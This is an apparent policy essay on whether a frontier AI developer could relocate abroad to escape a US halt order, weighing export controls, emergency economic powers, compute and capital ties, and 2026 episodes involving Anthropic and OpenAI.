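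The essay finally argues that the government would want to use these powers. It compares a frontier developer's departure to the arms manufacturer Lockheed Martin announcing a move to Canada, and notes that both parties treat leadership in AI as a matter of national security. The Trump administration has let companies sell advanced chips to China, but Redwood Research replies that those sales earn money for American chipmakers and that the government can stop them later, whereas it could hardly force a company to return. The reply is reasonable, but Americans would also have a financial interest in a departing developer. US persons own 70% of the example company, and they would lobby against a freeze that destroyed their investment.

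### Compute and capital

Anton Leicht, an AI expert at the Carnegie Endowment for International Peace, reached a similar conclusion in *Can You Poach A Frontier Lab?*, a response to Europeans who hoped that Anthropic would move to Europe. The company was then in a dispute with the Pentagon over military use of its models. Leicht described frontier developers as "fairly thin wrappers around available compute". Anthropic had about a million chips coming online at a single Amazon project in the United States, while the European Union's public supercomputing network had roughly 57,000 AI processors in total. The comparison is rough because the processors differ in power, but no plausible adjustment would close the gap.

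Capital also ties developers to the United States. They spend more than European markets could readily supply, and Anthropic could sell shares to the public on far better terms in New York than in London. *The China Clause*, a newsletter article by Zhou (2026), reports that Anthropic has filed for a listing on Nasdaq.

Some of these ties would keep a developer in the United States even if officials did nothing, because other countries lack the data centres and investors it needs. But Leicht assumes that the developer is racing other American companies and cannot risk falling behind.

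### Powers that do not depend on nationality

Like the chip restrictions on Huawei, these powers depend on American goods and technology, or on property and transactions within American jurisdiction. They would therefore cover the example company after any of its three moves, but that coverage would not make it an American company.

These powers might not prevent a change of nationality either. Redwood Research is considering a company that moves its whole business, but a company can make Move 1 without moving any chips or people.

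| Power | What it applies to | Could it stop the conversion in Move 1? | What it could do afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|
| Export controls on chips | The chips | No, because no chip has to move | Refuse licences for chips going to State F |
| Export controls on model weights | The weights, and foreigners who receive them | Probably not, because the weights can stay in California | Forbid sending the weights to State F |
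| Emergency powers act | Property and transactions with a foreign interest | Doubtful, because the company transfers nothing | Freeze the company's property in the United States |

Reincorporating abroad would weaken the government's claim to regulate the company as a national, but it would also make the company's property easier to freeze, as the last row shows. While the company is a Delaware corporation, the government has to find a foreign interest in each asset it wants to freeze. Once the company converts, it is itself foreign, so everything it owns in the United States has a foreign owner.

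### The limits of the emergency powers act

Before a conversion, a developer could argue that paying its own American employees or moving money between its American bank accounts involves no foreign interest. The government would point to the Gulf fund's 20% stake. In corporate law a shareholder does not own the company's assets, but courts have read the act more broadly. In 2002 a federal appeals court refused to unfreeze the assets of Global Relief Foundation, an Illinois charity, and held that a beneficial interest was enough, even without legal ownership. The government would have a much easier case with a payment to a State F landlord or data centre.

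Model weights are harder to stop under this act, because it does not let the President ban the export of "information or informational materials" in any format. When President Trump used the act against TikTok in 2020, two federal courts blocked the restrictions, partly because of this exemption. A developer would argue that its weights are information in a file. The government would answer that they are a working tool, and that the exemption does not cover exports that other laws control to prevent weapons proliferation or terrorism. The Treasury's sanctions rules also limit the exemption to material that already exists in full, which would probably exclude a partly trained model. The government's arguments are respectable, but it would be safer relying on export control law, which has no such general exemption.

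In February 2026 the Supreme Court held in *Learning Resources v. Trump* that the act does not authorise tariffs. Redwood Research considers the ruling "significantly different" because a tariff is a tax and blocking a departure is a prohibition. The distinction is sound, since the act expressly lets the President "prevent or prohibit" transactions and does not mention tariffs. But three of the six justices in the majority also thought that a power of such economic importance needed clear authority from Congress. A developer could make the same argument about a power to keep an American company in the country. It would have a fair chance against an order that simply forbade it to leave, but a poor one against an order freezing a payment to State F, because presidents have always used the act for orders of that kind.

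### The June 2026 directive to Anthropic

Redwood Research says that moving intellectual property abroad would be illegal. Moving model weights abroad would ordinarily be illegal only if the government had already imposed a control on them. In June 2026 the Commerce Department showed that it could impose one quickly.

According to Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access* (2026), the company was ordered on 12 June to suspend foreign nationals' access to two of its models, Fable 5 and Mythos 5. The order covered foreigners inside the United States and Anthropic's own foreign employees. To be sure of complying, Anthropic turned off both models for all its customers.

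The government did not publish the directive. Just Security's *Legal Considerations Related to the Anthropic “Export Controls Directive”* infers that its most likely basis was a 2018 export control law. That law lets the department tell a company by private letter that it needs a licence for activity that may involve developing weapons of mass destruction. Officials had often used such letters to stop chip sales to particular Chinese buyers, but never so broadly, and no export control had applied to these models before. Congress has exempted most decisions under the 2018 law from the usual court review of agency action, so a similar letter would be hard for a developer to challenge.

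An order of this kind would be a serious obstacle to Moves 2 and 3. American export law treats giving controlled technology to a foreigner inside the United States as an export, called a deemed export. The department could therefore bar a developer from sending its weights to a laboratory in State F, and also bar State F researchers from working with those weights in San Francisco. When the department withdrew the controls on 30 June, it expressly included deemed exports, according to the letter quoted in Fox Business' *Trump administration lifts Claude Mythos 5, Fable 5 export restrictions*.

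The directive is good evidence that the government can confine a model to Americans at a few hours' notice. It is weak evidence that the government could stop research, because Anthropic's American employees could still develop the models. It also shows that a developer's suppliers may help prompt government action as well as comply with it. Nolan (2026), in *The week that changed AI*, reports that a phone call from Amazon's chief executive, Andy Jassy, set off the events that led to the directive. Amazon provides much of Anthropic's computing and is one of its major investors.

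### Whether Anthropic considered moving

Anthropic's statement does not mention relocation. The company disagreed with the directive, called it a misunderstanding and said it was working to restore access. Fortune (2026) reports that the company sent senior technical staff to Washington that weekend to argue its case.

After Anthropic's dispute with the Pentagon, London's mayor wrote to its chief executive, Dario Amodei, inviting the company to move to London, according to City AM's *Sadiq Khan invites Anthropic to move to London*. Matthias Mieves, a German Social Democrat, suggested Berlin, Paris or Munich, DW reported. In late June, Austria's state secretary for digitalisation, Alexander Pröll, asked the European Commission to explore establishing Anthropic in the European Union. He did not specify whether this meant a subsidiary, an equity stake or a looser arrangement, according to The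 Next Web's *Austria asks the EU to consider giving Anthropic a home in Europe* (2026), which reports no reply from Anthropic.

The closest Anthropic came to a public answer was in February, before most of these offers, when Amodei told CBS that "we are patriotic Americans" (quoted in Fortune, 2026), but he was talking about the Pentagon, not about moving. The lack of a public answer is poor evidence of what the company privately wanted. Leicht had predicted that if an offer became prominent, Anthropic would have to reject it visibly or risk further retaliation.

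*Anthropic IPO filing warns of ‘political backlash’ over AI safety* (Stanciuc, 2026) reports that Anthropic's share-sale filing warns investors of "disproportionate regulatory action" over the company's views on safety. Zhou reports a separate warning that tighter Western rules could help competitors in less regulated places. Neither warning is a plan to leave the United States, and an American listing makes leaving harder.

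### Computing abroad and slow moves

The case against leaving weakens as developers use more computing abroad. *The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) cites an estimate by the research group Epoch AI that the United States and China control about 90% of the world's AI computing infrastructure. However, some of the infrastructure under American control is abroad, since American companies own data centres in many countries. State F could order an American-owned data centre on its territory to keep operating, much as France requisitioned Dresser France's services in 1982, but it could not make American suppliers replace broken chips.

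Suppose the example company has 10% of its computing in State F and plans a training run that would take three months on all its chips. If speed falls in proportion, the run would take 30 months on the State F chips alone. If a third of the company's computing were there, the run would take nine months. Either run could finish during a halt lasting several years.

Leicht recommends that America's allies attract developers gradually, with government contracts, quick permits for data centres and investment from pension funds, aiming to host a sizeable minority of their computing and business. Some expansion of this kind is already happening. *Anthropic opens a Singapore office and signs an AI safety MOU* (Constantin, 2026) describes a new office and an agreement with Singapore's government on safety and model evaluation. *Explained* (Aishwarya Lakshmi T, 2026) reports that Anthropic serves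 Indian customers from computers it rents from Amazon in India. Running a finished model for customers takes different planning from training a new one, and neither example suggests that Anthropic is leaving the United States.

The least convincing part of Redwood Research's essay is its expectation that even a gradual departure would provoke a substantial backlash. Officials would have to distinguish the first stages of a departure from ordinary expansion abroad, which they usually encourage because they want other countries to use American AI. A developer could fill a data centre in Singapore with chips while its American headquarters exempted it from the licence requirement, and move the headquarters later. It would then need licences for new chips but would already have the ones in Singapore.

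A government could set a limit in advance on how much of its computing a company may keep abroad. The Biden administration issued a rule, since rescinded, that required companies to keep at least half of their computing in the United States. Such a rule would be easier to apply than a judgment about a company's intentions. It would also work alongside an exit-approval requirement, which controls where a company is incorporated but not where its chips are located.

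### OpenAI and California

In September 2025 the Wall Street Journal reported that OpenAI executives had discussed leaving California as a last resort. The company wanted to restructure its for-profit business, and California's attorney general, Rob Bonta, was reviewing the plan because a charity controlled OpenAI. OpenAI said it had no plans to leave. In October Bonta agreed not to oppose the restructuring and announced that the company had promised to stay in California. OpenAI's chief executive, Sam Altman, said he had told Bonta that the company would not threaten to leave if the state sued.

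OpenAI could have moved to Texas without changing its nationality, and California has no export controls that could have stopped it. A threat to leave is therefore more credible against a state than against the federal government. But this threat might have achieved little, because Attorney General Bonta's authority came from the charity's assets, and OpenAI could not easily have ended that authority by moving its offices.

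The commitment is still a useful model. OpenAI needed Attorney General Bonta's cooperation and promised to stay in return. The federal government could ask for a similar promise when a developer wants a large contract, public land for a data centre or a licence to export chips. If the developer later left, the government could sue for breach of contract without having to show that the company was still American.

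### A government that wants a halt

Redwood Research's claim about political will depends on the government wanting to keep its lead in AI. Such a government would stop a developer from leaving to keep it working in California. A halt order would prevent that work, which changes the incentives of both the government and the developer.

A developer ordered to halt development would have less to lose by leaving. Its American chips are worth much less to it if it may not use them for research. If the order also covers its American rivals, a developer that leaves with a tenth of its computing power could still overtake them. The loss of competitive position, which is central to the argument in both essays, would then deter it less. It would still risk its American revenue, because the order would let it keep selling existing models, and it would still have to compete with Chinese companies.

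The government's threat to ruin a departing company becomes more credible if officials want the research to stop, because they would lose nothing they valued if the company ran out of chips and money in State F. Officials who want to keep the country's lead would be reluctant to destroy one of its best developers and might offer it better terms to stay.

Most governments include some officials who want to restrict AI developers and others who worry more about losing them to rival countries. Axios' *The hidden risk of Trump's Anthropic crackdown* describes how, within about a month in 2026, the Trump administration delayed an order on reporting advanced models for fear of falling behind China, issued a weaker one that ruled out mandatory licensing, and then imposed export controls on Anthropic. If a developer under a halt order seemed likely to resume its work abroad, some officials would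 want to freeze its assets and others would want to lift the order so that it stayed. The developer could benefit from that disagreement without leaving, as long as enough officials believed it could leave.
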